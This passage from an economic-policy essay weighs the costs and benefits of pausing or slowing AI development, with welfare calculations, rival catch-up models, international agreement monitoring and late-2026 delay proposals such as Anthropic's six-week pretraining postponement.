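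Gan does not combine risk and service value into one measure of welfare, but a rough combination depends heavily on the 75% risk at full speed. If a catastrophe ended all services, full speed would deliver on average at most 31% of its potential five-year value, because most of that value comes after the dangerous period. Learn-then-replay would deliver 0.92 × 87%, or about 80%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and every hazard fell in proportion, full speed would deliver at least 90% and learn-then-replay about 86%. Full speed would then be better over five years, but this comparison ignores everything survivors could enjoy afterwards.

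Gan's central case also favours pausing at the start, whereas Bostrom favours pausing once the most powerful system exists. Early safety research protects people for longer, but stronger models may make later research more productive, and lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones. If research becomes three times as productive as capability rises, and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end, the best date for a 12-month pause in Gan's model moves from the start to month 9.2. Pausing then is modestly better than pausing immediately, with a risk of 27% rather than 30%.

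### Other risks, rivals and pauses that achieve nothing

A pause leaves other dangers in place. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that advanced AI could eventually prevent many of these deaths. Advanced AI might also protect humanity from engineered diseases or nuclear war. If the growth gain in example A already includes longer lives, the 10% cut in G accounts for the deaths that the pause would fail to prevent, so subtracting them again would count them twice. But the example leaves out the chance of extinction from other causes during the delay. If AI would have removed that danger, an added risk of 0.07% cancels the benefit of the partial pause when p and V are independent, compared with 0.56% under perfect positive dependence.

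If the pause doesn't lower the risk from AI, the loss from giving up a tenth of G is 0.017 under independence, 0.014 under perfect positive dependence and 0.020 under perfect negative dependence. A positive link reduces this loss but never makes such a pause worthwhile.

Slowing AI development can raise the risk of catastrophe. If safety research produces no useful knowledge, a company that develops more slowly spends longer operating dangerous models at each level of capability. Under that assumption, stretching development from 18 to 30 months by limiting computing power for research adds 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario. Requiring researchers to use older models adds 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the current models are most dangerous.

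In the same scenario, an early 12-month pause instead lowers the chance by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company moves through the most dangerous levels faster when it resumes. But the burst of progress after a pause could increase the risk if haste makes each step more dangerous, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider possible.

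Rivals could also keep developing AI during a pause. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had argued that an AI regulator would handicap the United States relative to China, which would not accept the same constraints. If a pause let a less careful rival take the lead, p could rise. In example A, a pause that raised p by a tenth and lowered G by a tenth would reduce expected welfare by about 0.035 under every link.

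How soon a rival would catch up depends on how much of its progress comes from copying the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress this way. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The AI Futures Project likewise argues that slowing American companies would slow China too. But some rules in Gan's model reduce the danger from the leader while raising the total danger, because they slow the leader near the end and let a second country develop highly capable systems at the same time.

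An agreement between both countries avoids this problem only if each can detect and respond to a secret advance by the other. This gets harder as computing power grows, because either side could restart development and pull ahead more quickly. In Gan's example, an agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. These times depend on assumed national interests and costs, but they show why a long pause would need stronger monitoring than a short one.

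### The delays of late 2026

The 2026 proposals differ in how long they would slow development and what would trigger the slowdown. The AI Futures Project's options include a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a rule that companies use only older models for AI research, and a cap on each company's risk. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement calling on AI companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing development, with independent verification.

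Anthropic adopted a much smaller delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei's legislative proposals go further and include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

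A simple calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 2%, postponing AI's growth by T years multiplies the growth gain, G, by e^(−0.02T). A six-week delay therefore reduces G by 0.23%, a one-year delay by about 2%, and a 5.3-year delay by the tenth assumed in the partial pause. The table gives the proportional fall in p that would justify each delay in example A.

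| Delay | Independent | Perfect positive | Perfect negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.22% | 0.16% | 0.29% |
| One year | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 5.3 years | 9.6% | 7.2% | 12.8% |

For a six-week pause to be worthwhile, the average extinction probability would have to fall from 15% to about 14.97% if p and V are independent. A smaller fall is enough if the pause also postpones any extinction, because people live through the extra weeks. The link changes the required fall by a factor of almost two, but the fall is small in every case. Whether a short pause lowers the risk at all therefore matters more than the link.

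These figures assume that the whole frontier is delayed. One company's delay may have much less effect on both growth and risk if its competitors continue. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Moving staff to safety work could reduce the risk even if competitors prevent any delay in the frontier.

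The loss from a longer pause is harder to estimate because existing models would remain available. Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, says this question lacks good analysis and notes that businesses could keep adapting those models and reorganising their work around them. If much of the growth gain came from such changes, the calculation above would overstate the loss from pausing.

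Other proposals would wait for evidence before slowing development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes a plan to define in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous enough to justify slowing development. This resembles the conditional pause in example A, which is worthwhile under any link. But that example assumes the government can recognise the dangerous world before the risk arrives. If the warning comes only after a company has built the dangerous system, people will already have faced part of the risk the pause was meant to remove.
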